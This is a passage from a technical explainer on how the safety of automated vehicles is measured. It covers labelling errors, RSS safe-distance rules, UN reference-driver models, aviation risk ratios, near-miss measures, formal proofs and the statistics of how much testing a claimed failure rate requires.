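The recovery rate also depended heavily on the steering program. With the same roads, weather and camera software, the correction worked in all 15 unsafe scenarios for one program but in only 6 for another. A recovery rate of 73% therefore describes a particular combination of recognition and decision functions.

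On test data, the estimated set contained the true situation 91.2% of the time, far short of the 100% that the proof requires. If the failures were independent, the chance of 50 successive reports without one would be only about 1%. So many trips still ended safely, however, which suggests that the failures come in clusters or that most are too small to matter. As the researchers acknowledge, nobody can establish from samples that the set always contains the true situation, so the mathematical guarantee rests on a statistical estimate. The experiment also involved lanes and a single car ahead, which are much easier to describe than pedestrians.

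### Errors in the reference labels

All these measures except the simulated ones depend on human labels, and Volk and colleagues note that the usual scores cover only labelled objects. If a labeller overlooks a pedestrian, the score does not penalise a detector that misses the same person, and it counts a correct detection as a false alarm.

The two kinds of error do not cancel out, because people and detectors tend to have trouble recognising the same pedestrians. Suppose 10,000 pedestrians appear in the shuttle's recordings and the labellers overlook 100 of them, mostly far away or in the dark. The detector misses 50 of the 9,900 labelled pedestrians and 60 of the 100 unlabelled ones. Its measured miss rate is 0.5%, but its true miss rate is 1.1%.

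If two people label the same recordings separately, comparing their lists gives an estimate of how much both missed. If one finds 900 pedestrians, the other finds 800, and 750 appear in both lists, the estimated total is 900 × 800 ÷ 750 = 960. The two lists together contain 950 pedestrians, so about 10 are missing from both. This estimate assumes that the labellers' misses are independent. If both miss the same people in dark clothes, the real number missing from both lists is higher.

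Labelling from lidar as well as camera images helps in the dark. Simulated scenes come with complete labels, but their pedestrians are only as varied as the programmers made them. Labels can also be too far apart in time. nuScenes provides them every half second, in which the shuttle covers 2.8 metres, more than a third of its stopping distance, so those labels could not show precisely when its detector first reported somebody stepping off the kerb.

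## How is the quality of decisions measured?

Testers can check a detection against a label that records whether a pedestrian was on the crossing, but decisions have no such labels. Suppose the illustrative shuttle approaches a woman standing at the kerb, looking at her phone. It could stop, slow to walking pace, or drive on and prepare to brake, and careful human drivers would disagree about which is best. Testers also cannot judge the decision by its outcome alone. Slowing may have been right even if a cyclist then runs into the shuttle from behind, and driving on at full speed would be a poor decision even if the woman stays where she is and nobody is hurt.

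Traffic rules do not always identify the right action. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi et al., 2020) calls a system reliable if it consistently makes good decisions, and adds that a good decision may break a rule, for example by driving briefly on the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash. An assessor may therefore need to know the reason for an action. A speed log would look the same whether a car was speeding because it had the wrong speed limit in memory or because it was escaping a collision.

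Goals also conflict. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, give the example of a passenger who urgently asks to get out where there is no safe place to stop. To score the vehicle's response, someone must first decide how much the passenger's wish counts against the risk. Harel and colleagues argue that engineers lack adequate languages for writing down such decisions, and that nobody will have anticipated many of the situations during development.

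Engineers use several partial measures of decision quality. They compare a system's decisions with a rule, with a model of a good driver, or with what would happen if the system did nothing. They also measure how close the vehicle came to a crash.

### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

In an open-loop test, a planner receives recorded data and produces a plan at each moment. Testers compare the plan with the path the human driver took, but the plan has no effect on what happens next in the recording. In a closed-loop test, the planner's commands move the vehicle, in a simulator or on a real road, so each decision affects the situation in which the planner makes the next one.

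For example, developers might replay recordings of a minibus driver stopping at the shuttle's crossing, and the shuttle's planner might always brake half a second later than she did. In an open-loop test, the plans differ from the recording only briefly, because the recorded minibus soon slows down anyway. In a closed-loop test, the shuttle stops 2.8 metres further on, possibly on the crossing. Open-loop scoring can also penalise a planner for being more careful than the recorded driver, for example when it passes a parked van a little more widely.

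The two kinds of test can produce opposite rankings. Researchers at the University of Tübingen reported in 2023 that on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded city driving, the planners that best matched the recorded paths drove poorly in closed-loop simulation, while a simple planner based on hand-written rules drove best.

Closed-loop simulation depends on how its developers program other road users to react. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that checking a simulator is as hard as checking the driving software itself. A simulator that predicts accident rates accurately for one version of the software may not do so for the next. The new version might, once in 100 million cases, behave in a way that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. The simulator may not reproduce that confusion, because the old version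 never provoked it.

This argument is sound for the very rare failures that concerned the researchers, but it is much weaker for common ones. If a planner hits simulated pedestrians once in a hundred approaches, its developers have learned something useful even from a crude simulator.

### A rule for keeping a safe distance

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, and proposed to judge decisions by explicit rules. Their approach, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), starts from five principles:

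- do not hit anyone from behind;
- do not cut in recklessly;
- give way even to people who should have given way to you;
- take care where visibility is limited;
- avoid any crash you can avoid without causing another.

They turn the first principle into a minimum distance between two cars in the same lane. It assumes the worst plausible sequence of events, in which the car in front brakes as hard as it can while the car behind accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes only moderately:

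safe distance = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² ÷ (2b) − v_f² ÷ (2B)

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time, b is the minimum braking it will apply afterwards, and B is the front car's maximum braking. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 7.5 + 0.25 = 7.75 metres before it brakes, reaching 16 metres per second. It then needs 16² ÷ 8 = 32 metres to stop. The front car stops within 15² ÷ 16 = 14.1 metres. The safe distance is 7.75 + 32 − 14.1, or about 25.7 metres.

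Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains why the safe-distance condition guarantees future safety, even though a vehicle can check it instantly using only present speeds and positions. If the rear car starts at a safe distance, the gap is smallest either at the start or when the rear car comes to rest, and the formula keeps it above zero at both moments. Whenever the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car must make the "proper response", which is to brake at a rate of at least b once the response time is over. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the proof to a whole journey by showing that each dangerous period ends without a collision, either because the distance is safe again or because the car has stopped.

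When several vehicles are nearby, the car calculates a separate acceleration limit for each one and applies the strictest. Cars that meet head-on are both expected to brake, so with the same figures, two cars each travelling at 15 metres per second would need 79.5 metres between them.

Testers can use RSS to measure how often the car lets a distance become unsafe and how often it then responds properly. Both measures depend on the chosen parameter values, as the next table shows for the same two cars.

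| Changed assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7 m |
| The rear car responds in 1 second | 38.1 m |
| The rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 15.0 m |
| The front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 28.5 m |
| The front car can stop instantly | 39.8 m |

For comparison, a UN rule for automated lane keeping sets a minimum time gap that grows with speed. Its table of gaps, as reproduced in the legal database Lexploria, gives a distance of about 23 metres at 54 km/h.

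If the car in front brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of the 8 assumed in the formula, the rear car is 2.8 metres too close and in the worst case hits it at about 17 km/h. A sensor that overestimates the gap by 2.8 metres has the same effect. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the front car's true braking ability is unknown. Assuming a very high value protects against unexpectedly hard braking but makes the rear car keep such a large gap that it obstructs traffic, so they want regulators to set the values.

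A deeper objection to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is that it measures blame rather than how often cars crash. Hasuo concludes that a vehicle which respects the RSS principles is not responsible for an accident, and regards this as useful for settling liability. But a fleet could be blameless in every crash and still crash often, for instance because its correct but abrupt braking surprises the drivers behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that no car can rule out every collision, since a car boxed in on a motorway cannot escape if the cars around it steer into it. Their fifth principle also requires a car to make up for other people's mistakes where it can. This answers part of the objection, but field data are still needed to determine how often a blameless car crashes.

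### What IEEE 2846 took from RSS

The engineering association IEEE published the standard IEEE 2846 in April 2022. Its working group reviewed RSS and several other formal models, including Rulebooks (IEEE, 2021). The standard keeps the central idea of RSS, that a vehicle has to assume limits on what others will do, but does not prescribe the RSS formula. For each of a set of common situations, it lists which limits a developer's model must consider. For a pedestrian at a crossing, for example, the model must assume a maximum speed, turning rate and response time, according to an IEEE overview written shortly before publication (IEEE, 2022).

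The overview gives symbols for these limits but no required values, and the standard sets no pass mark. The values chosen strongly affect how often the illustrative shuttle would brake. It takes about 2.35 seconds to stop, during which someone walking at 1.8 metres per second covers 4.2 metres and someone jogging at 4 metres per second covers 9.4. Both speeds come from research that the working group collected. That research also includes a runner at 12.4 metres per second, about the top speed of a world-record sprinter, who would cover 29 metres. If a developer assumed such a runner, the shuttle would have to brake for nearly everybody on the pavement, but assuming only walkers would leave out a child running after a ball.

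The working group's page, IEEE's *WG*, states that IEEE 2846 leaves out errors of perception and prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. The overview's claim that only this standard offers a framework for acceptable risk is therefore too generous. The standard's practical benefit is that developers who follow it have to write down their assumptions, so an assessor can compare them with measured behaviour. A later document, IEEE 3321-2024, gives guidance on choosing and checking the values for these assumptions.

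### The "competent and careful" driver

Another measure is whether a good human driver would have avoided the collision. UN Regulation 157 uses it for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways without constant supervision. According to the United Nations, the regulation took effect on 22 January 2021. Amendments listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) raised the top speed to 130 km/h and added lane changes.

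Annex 3 of the regulation from UNECE, the UN body for vehicle rules, covers three emergencies: another car cuts in, the car ahead swerves away and reveals a slower one, or the car ahead brakes hard. Engineers simulate a "competent and careful" driver in the same emergency. If the simulated driver avoids the collision, the collision counts as preventable and the automated system must avoid it too.

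For a car cutting in, the first of the annex's two driver models works as follows:

1. The driver notices nothing unusual until the other car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. The driver brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds.
4. Braking reaches 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared, after 0.6 seconds.

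Suppose an automated car at 60 km/h meets a car at 40 km/h that is moving into its lane. The gap shrinks by 5.6 metres every second, so it closes by 6.4 metres before the model driver brakes and by another 3.6 metres while the speeds become equal. A collision is therefore preventable if the gap was more than 10 metres when the other car left its normal position, although this rough calculation ignores how long the other car takes to move sideways.

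The regulation also has a simpler test, which requires the automated car to avoid a crash if the time to collision is above a threshold. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) implements this test with a reaction time of 0.35 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared. At the speeds in the example, the threshold is about 0.8 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 metres. Draft EU rules for driverless vehicles included a similar formula, to apply once the other vehicle is more than 30 centimetres inside the lane. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) objects that this cut-off is arbitrary, leaves out common dangerous situations and gives no credit for recognising a lane change earlier.

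UNECE's second driver model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, brakes in anticipation of danger. It rates the risk from 0 to 1 and brakes harder as the rating rises, with a maximum of 4 metres per second squared for a developing risk and 6 for an imminent collision.

### Are these drivers competent and careful?

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 real near-crashes from an American study in which more than 3,000 volunteers drove cars with cameras and radar. In each case, another car cut in and the driver avoided a crash by braking. They reconstructed the cars' movements, removed the driver's braking and let each model drive instead, while the other car followed its recorded path.

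The first model did not brake in four cases, none of which ended in a collision. In the other 34, it usually braked later than the real driver, by a median of half a second, and it crashed in three. Without braking, 24 of the 38 cases would have ended in a collision, so the model failed in one in eight of the cases that required braking.

The three crashes involved cars that moved sideways quickly, and the model reacts no faster to these than to slow ones. For example, a car 1.8 metres wide might be drifting out of a lane 3.5 metres wide. During the model's reaction time of 1.15 seconds, the car would get 10 centimetres into the next lane at a sideways speed of 0.5 metres per second, and 1.25 metres into it at 1.5 metres per second.

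The fuzzy model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 of 38 cases, by a median of 0.7 seconds over all cases and by more than two seconds in five cases. Once it braked for a car still two lanes away. This makes the model too strict a benchmark in one respect, because a collision may count as preventable even when avoiding it would require braking for a slight drift that any sensible person would ignore.

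The sample is biased, since a near-crash is by definition an event in which the driver avoided a crash. Olleja and colleagues point out that only three of the 685 events they started from were crashes, so leaving crashes out changed little. They also excluded distracted drivers, but two-thirds of the remaining drivers were under 35, which suggests that the group was no more careful than average. If so, a model of a careful driver should brake at least as early as these drivers did, and the first model did not. This result applies only to cut-ins.

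One remedy is to replace the single driver with a range of drivers. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) assumes reaction times with a mean of 0.92 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.28, and braking of up to 6 metres per second squared. With these figures, roughly one driver in twelve would be too slow in the example with the 10-metre gap. A collision then has a probability of being preventable, and somebody must choose what percentage of drivers the automated car has to match.

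Researchers have also used a reference driver to judge how an automated car affects other drivers. *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (2025) examined automated lane changes in live traffic and used the fuzzy model to simulate how an attentive driver in the car behind would have reacted. It also compared the gaps with the minimum given by a UN formula, which assumes that the driver behind reacts in 1.4 seconds, brakes at 3 metres per second squared and wants to keep a one-second gap. If that driver is travelling at 30 metres per second and the automated car at 25, the gap must be at least 36 metres.

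### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, built its own reference driver, called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"). This driver is sober and never looks away from the developing danger, which no real person manages all the time. Its reaction time depends on how quickly evidence builds up that the other road user isn't doing what a driver would expect, so it responds faster to a sudden swerve than to a gradual drift. This addresses the weakness that Olleja and colleagues found in the UN model.

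The model followed an earlier study, published in 2021, in which Waymo's researchers reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from between 2008 and 2017 in and around Chandler, Arizona, where the company operated. They replaced one of the vehicles in each simulation with a car running Waymo's software. In 52 simulations it replaced the vehicle that started the conflict, and it avoided all of those crashes. In 39 it replaced the other vehicle. It avoided 32 of those crashes, made 4 less severe and made no difference in 3, where another vehicle struck it from behind.

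The first result is almost guaranteed, because software that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights does not start such conflicts. The second is more informative but lacks a comparison. Waymo provided one in 2022 by placing the NIEON driver model in the responding role in reconstructed fatal crashes. The model prevented 62.5% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, while Waymo's software prevented 75% and reduced the risk by 93%. The difference in prevented crashes is one in eight, on a small set of cases.

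These studies are out of date as evidence about the software, which has changed many times since. Better software would not remove another limitation, which is that they included only crashes that human drivers had. A driverless car could avoid all of these and still cause new kinds of crash, such as the one involving Uber's test car in Tempe. Waymo has since used the NIEON driver as a benchmark in a wider programme of simulated and test-track conflicts, which includes situations beyond past fatal crashes. Waymo chose the model, the cases and the simulator, so its results are weaker evidence than those of an independent test would be.

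Some critics rightly doubt that anyone can build a complete model of a reference driver. People read a cyclist's glance, wave each other through and slow down outside a school before any child appears, and no equation covers all of that. Both UN models can only brake. To be useful as a benchmark, though, a model only needs to give reasonable answers in the emergencies to which testers apply it, and Olleja and colleagues show that testers can check those answers against real drivers. UNECE also treats the reference driver as a minimum and expects automated systems to prevent some collisions that people could not.

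An incomplete model cannot be used to assess driving before an emergency. The simulation begins when the conflict does, at the recorded vehicle's speed and distance, so this kind of test gives no credit to a driver who avoids the conflict by staying well back from an erratic car.

### The risk ratio in aviation

Aviation regulators specified the quality of a decision function long before driverless taxis existed. Collision-avoidance systems on airliners tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Drones need a similar function, called detect and avoid, because no pilot on board can look out of the window. The standard measure is the risk ratio:

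risk ratio = probability of a near mid-air collision with the system ÷ probability without it

A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet (about 150 metres) horizontally and 100 feet (about 30 metres) vertically. Engineers draw many encounters from a statistical model of real radar tracks and simulate each one with and without the collision avoidance system. Suppose 1,000 simulated encounters end in a near-collision without the system. With it, 150 of those encounters still do, and its manoeuvres cause 30 new near-collisions. The risk ratio is (150 + 30) ÷ 1,000 = 0.18.

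The table gives the highest ratios permitted by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), by the standards body ASTM (in F3442), and by SORA, a method many authorities use to assess the risk of drone operations.

| Requirement | Situation | Highest risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO, airliners | The other aircraft has no such system | 0.18 |
| | It has one but does not respond | 0.32 |
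| | Both aircraft respond | 0.04 |
| ASTM F3442, small drones | The other aircraft transmits its position | 0.18 |
| | It does not | 0.30 |
| SORA, drones | Low collision risk in the airspace | 0.66 |
| | Medium risk | 0.33 |
| | High risk | 0.10 |

With this measure, a developer knows the required quality before writing any software. The measure also solves the problem of good decisions that end badly, because it reflects a whole policy's performance over many encounters. A manoeuvre that makes one encounter worse counts against the system, but only as one case among thousands.

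However, the ratio depends on the mix of encounters. Suppose a system has a ratio of 0.1 in easy encounters and 0.5 in hard ones. If hard encounters account for 20% of the near-collisions that would happen without the system, the overall ratio is 0.18. If they account for half, it is 0.30, and the same system fails the stricter limit. Regulators reduce this problem by prescribing the encounters or the statistical model behind them, and by requiring separate ratios for different kinds of traffic. A single ratio also doesn't show how many near-collisions the system causes itself, so analysts usually report those separately.

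Road engineers cannot simply copy the method. An aircraft without a collision-avoidance system continues on its course, which provides a clear baseline, but a shuttle without a decision function does not drive at all. Engineers therefore have to choose a baseline. They usually choose a human driver, so the comparison again depends on the reference models. Road situations are also harder to describe, because a single street corner may have twenty people on it, while an encounter in the air involves few aircraft and a handful of speeds and angles.

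### Near misses as a stand-in for crashes

Surrogate safety measures do not need a model driver. They record how close a vehicle came to a crash, and such close calls are common enough to count. The best known is the time to collision:

time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

The illustrative shuttle, 12 metres from a pedestrian at 5.6 metres per second, has a time to collision of 2.2 seconds. Time to collision misses some dangers. If one car follows two metres behind another at the same speed, their time to collision is infinite because the gap is not closing, but if the front car brakes, the rear car will hit it. Testers therefore combine time to collision with other measures, such as the required braking described earlier, or the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) also lists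 jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which some researchers take as a sign of risk.

Such measures can reveal weaknesses that a count of crashes misses. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) describes an October 2026 test of how Autoware, an open-source driving program, responds to cars cutting in. Autoware had no collisions in 108 runs and passed. By time to collision, 98 of the runs were in the most cautious class. However, Autoware hardly adjusted its braking to the urgency of the situation. The braking required ranged from 0.1 to 4.9 metres per second squared, but its average braking was always between 1.65 and 2.07. In 98 runs it was braking from the first moment of the test, so its measured reaction time of zero is little evidence of how quickly it reacts to a surprise.

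Evidence is mixed on whether near misses predict crashes. In an American study of 100 cars with cameras, drivers had 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes. Guo, Klauer and colleagues analysed the data in 2010 and found that crashes and near-crashes tended to rise together, and that near-crashes understated the risk from factors such as inattention. In a 2008 validation study for the US Federal Highway Administration, the number of simulated conflicts at 83 intersections explained about 41% of the variation in their crash records, while a model based on traffic volume explained 68%. The simulation may explain the weaker result, since nobody observed the conflicts on the street.

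Events labeled as near-crashes can differ greatly in how close they came to a crash. In 14 of the 38 near-crashes that Olleja and colleagues studied, the cars would not have touched even if the driver had done nothing. Analysts can partly address this problem with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics. They fit a curve to only the most severe events and extend it to the point where the remaining margin is zero to predict how often crashes will occur. This prediction assumes that crashes are the far end of the same distribution.

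Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect the link between near misses and accidents to break down in rare, difficult cases. There is a specific reason to agree with them about automated vehicles. When humans drive, a near miss and a crash often have the same cause, such as a late glance, and differ only in luck. An automated car may keep generous distances from everything it detects and then hit the one person it does not detect. If the time to collision is calculated from the car's own list of objects, that person never appears in the statistics. Measuring with independent sensors, at the roadside or on a drone, avoids this problem. Near-miss measures are then useful for finding awkward behaviour and comparing versions of the same software, but a low rate of near misses does not establish a low rate of crashes.

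### Proving that a decision rule is safe

In formal verification, engineers model the vehicle, its decision rule and its surroundings mathematically and prove that no permitted sequence of events leads to a forbidden state. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) did this for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It modelled the motion of two cars with differential equations and proved separate theorems for cars driving in the same direction and cars driving towards each other. Such a proof covers every speed and starting distance, which no number of test drives can do.

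A related technique, model checking, suits decisions made in discrete steps. A program explores every state that a set of rules can reach. Farrell and colleagues describe its use on Care-O-bot, a household robot whose behaviour follows from groups of high-level rules, including some that users add. This works because people can read the rules. Farrell and colleagues note that symbolic decision-making is usually easier to verify, but learned decision-making works better on large problems.

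Developers can combine the two by having a learned planner propose a path and a small verified program check it. IEEE's overview describes such a trajectory monitor, which confirms that each planned path satisfies the assumptions. For the shuttle, the monitor would reject any path on which the vehicle could no longer stop for a walking pedestrian. Engineers would then have to prove only that the monitor and its emergency braking are correct. They would measure the planner's quality by how often the monitor rejects its paths.

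The proof of the RSS theorem assumes that the car in front brakes no harder than B, that the rear car can always brake at a rate of at least b, even on ice, and that the measured distances are correct. The events it excludes include ordinary crashes, such as a lorry ahead running into a bridge pier, as well as Hasuo's example of a comet that strikes the car in front and stops it dead. The program in the vehicle must also do what the mathematical model describes.

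In one case study from Farrell and colleagues, engineers wrote 20 requirements for a robotic arm that grasps space debris, verified parts of the design mathematically and added monitors to check the system as it ran. The monitors detected faults that the engineers had introduced on purpose. But some requirements that seemed to hold in simulation exceeded what the physical hardware could do.

A proof about a model is useful on real streets because it reduces a vague worry about all possible failures to a list of assumptions, and engineers can measure how often each one fails. Suppose that cars ahead brake harder than 8 metres per second squared once in 50,000 hours of following, and that in one of every five such events the automated car is closer than the 28.5 metres it would then need. The guarantee would then fail to cover the car once in 250,000 hours. Engineers can include that rate in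 an error budget alongside the miss rate of the recognition function.

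## How much testing does a claimed failure rate need?

The illustrative shuttle's error budget allows its recognition function 1 miss in 10,000 demands. A test of 10,000 demands without a miss does not establish that rate, because a function with a true miss rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of passing by luck. The test has to be long enough that such a function would be unlikely to pass.

### The sample-size formula

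If a function fails with probability p on each demand, and the demands are independent, it gets through n demands without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers choose a confidence level C and make the test so long that a function with failure rate p would pass with a probability of only 1 − C:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C, so n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ −ln(1 − C) ÷ p

At 95% confidence, the number of failure-free demands or hours needed is −ln(0.05), or about 3, divided by the claimed failure rate. A claim of 1 miss in 10,000 demands therefore needs 30,000 demands. A claim of 1 struck pedestrian in 10 million hours needs 30 million hours, which would take one shuttle 7,500 years at 4,000 hours a year, or a fleet of 1,000 shuttles 7.5 years.

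Somebody steps out in front of the shuttle only once per 100 hours, so collecting 30,000 demands in service would take 3 million hours. Testers can speed this up by staging demands with dummies on a test track. The result supports the collision target only if other protections prevent nine out of ten collisions.

The 95% means that a function with a miss rate above 1 in 10,000 would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000.

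A failure during the test lengthens it. With k failures, n must satisfy

1 − C = Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i demands out of n.

| Misses during the test | Demands needed to claim 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,100 |
| 10 | 169,600 |

Testers must choose a row before they start. If they plan 30,000 demands but extend the test to 47,400 after one miss, a function exactly at the limit has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. A good function can also fail the test. One that misses 1 in 100,000 demands, a tenth of the claimed rate, has a 26% chance of at least one miss in 30,000.

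### Rates that nobody can test

Aviation was the first field to face this problem. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that a catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole life of an aircraft type. An aircraft type may make up to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the limit is about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Testing one copy of a system for that long would take about 115,000 years, and running 1,000 copies day and night would still take more than a century.

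In a classic 1993 paper, Butler and Finelli, at NASA, argued that statistical testing cannot feasibly quantify the reliability of life-critical software. In another classic paper that year, Littlewood and Strigini asked how much a test should change an assessor's existing belief. According to Strigini's summary, in a mailing-list exchange that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, they found that the amount of operation feasible before certification added almost nothing to people's prior confidence in a claim of one accident in a billion hours. They also found such confidence implausible given the other evidence offered for it.

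*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied the formula to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. The table shows how far driverless cars would have to drive to support three kinds of claim at 95% confidence.

| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, after a test without any such event | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
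| The estimated rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than the human one (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles, and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion needed to detect a 20% improvement. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. Bloomfield and Rushby think that cars will have to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers before the public accepts them. Under the formula, showing that cars are 100 times safer would take 27.5 billion miles without a death.

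The figure of 275 million miles depends on the assumptions that the car and its surroundings stay the same throughout, that every mile is like every other, and that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also treat the human death rate as known and fixed, although it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. That rate includes motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile, so leaving them out would make the comparison stricter and the test longer. Kalra and Paddock acknowledge that most of these simplifications make their figures too low.

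Jones calls the estimate of centuries silly, because 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. His arithmetic is right, and it is a fair criticism of assuming a fleet of 100. But Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer can show before release, and a company that puts 100,000 cars on the road has already released them. Their table also gives grounds for some optimism, since a few million miles are enough for a first claim about the injury rate.

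### Using what engineers knew before the test

The sample-size formula ignores what engineers already know about the vehicle from design reviews, simulation and experience with similar systems. Bayesian inference combines this prior knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few assessors can justify that much detail.

Conservative Bayesian inference, as used in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), requires only three inputs: an engineering goal ε, the assessor's confidence θ that the system meets it, and a lower bound on any real system's failure rate. Many sets of detailed beliefs are compatible with these inputs, and the method uses the set that gives the least favourable result.

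Suppose that an assessor is 90% confident that the shuttle misses at most 1 person in a million, and wants to be 95% confident that it misses at most 1 in 10,000. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of belief falls on a miss rate just above 1 in 10,000, because a much worse function would probably give itself away during the test. The update after 7,550 demands without a miss then runs as follows:

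1. A function that misses 1 in a million would pass such a test with a probability of 99.2%.
2. A function that misses 1 in 10,000 would pass with a probability of 47%.
3. The new confidence is 0.9 × 0.992 ÷ (0.9 × 0.992 + 0.1 × 0.47), or 95%.

For a test without failures, the required length is

n ≈ ln[C × (1 − θ) ÷ ((1 − C) × θ)] ÷ (p − ε)

| Prior confidence that the shuttle misses at most 1 in a million | Demands needed without a miss |
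|---|---|
| 10% | 51,900 |
| 50% | 29,700 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 95% | 0 |

In the last row, an assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no test, so the claim is only as good as the reasons for that confidence. Zhao and colleagues also found that greater initial confidence reduces the testing needed to support a claim about road deaths. Someone 90% confident that a car meets an engineering goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to claim that it is at least as safe as human drivers, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. Someone 10% confident needs 476 million. No amount of driving can support a claim stricter than the engineering goal.

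A single failure removes the advantage of prior confidence. If the floor for the shuttle is 1 miss in 100 million and the function misses one person, the assessor with 90% prior confidence needs about 100,000 demands instead of 7,500. That is more than twice as many as the simple formula requires. A function as good as the assessor hoped would almost never miss anyone, so the miss is strong evidence that it is not that good.

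Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that poor records can make this method too optimistic. They studied a safety monitor that can fail by overlooking a danger or raising a false alarm. In their example, the monitor fails once after roughly 900 billion correct decisions. If the log records only that a failure occurred, about 10 billion further successes restore the assessor's 95% confidence. If it records which kind of failure occurred, about 10 trillion are needed. No number of further successes is enough if the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor would practically never fail in that way.

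These are worst cases with illustrative targets, so they do not predict how a real monitor would perform. But they show that a developer who keeps vaguer records gets an easier test, which is a perverse incentive. To remove it, Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the result for every combination of failure types that the log allows and accepting the least favourable.

### Building confidence in stages

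An operator cannot drive 30 million hours before opening a service. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem in which only large-scale deployment can remove the uncertainty about safety, but that uncertainty is a reason not to deploy. Companies deal with this by bootstrapping, the step from supervised to unsupervised driving that Troubitsyna and colleagues describe.

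Suppose ten shuttles run for a total of 40,000 hours in a year, with supervisors on board, and hit nobody. At 95% confidence, this supports a claim of at most one struck pedestrian per 13,000 hours, a rate about 750 times the operator's limit. The operator then runs 100 shuttles without supervisors for a year. If the true rate were as high as that upper bound, the shuttles would hit about 30 people. The real number would probably be much lower, but only prior knowledge can justify that expectation.

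The supervised year also measures the shuttle and its supervisor together. Each time the supervisor brakes, somebody has to work out what the shuttle would have done otherwise, and Salako and Muhammad note that this depends on a model of how events would have unfolded. Zhao and colleagues advise against basing safety claims on a falling rate of takeovers by human drivers.

Bloomfield and Rushby show that prior assurance can reduce the testing needed. Without it, a system that has run for n hours without failure has only an even chance of running for another n. If conventional methods have made engineers 95% confident that the system contains no dangerous fault, they can expect about ten times as many failure-free hours as they have tested. A manufacturer that needs 100,000 safe hours from a small fleet in its first year could then test for 10,000 hours and use the first year's experience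 to justify a larger fleet in the second.

The strength of that argument comes mostly from the 95% belief. If the remaining 5% falls on the worst possible failure rate, the chance of running safely for ten times as long as the test is about 96%, hardly more than before the test. The chance of running safely for just the length of the test again is almost 99%. Extending operation in small steps therefore limits how many people a wrong assumption can hurt.

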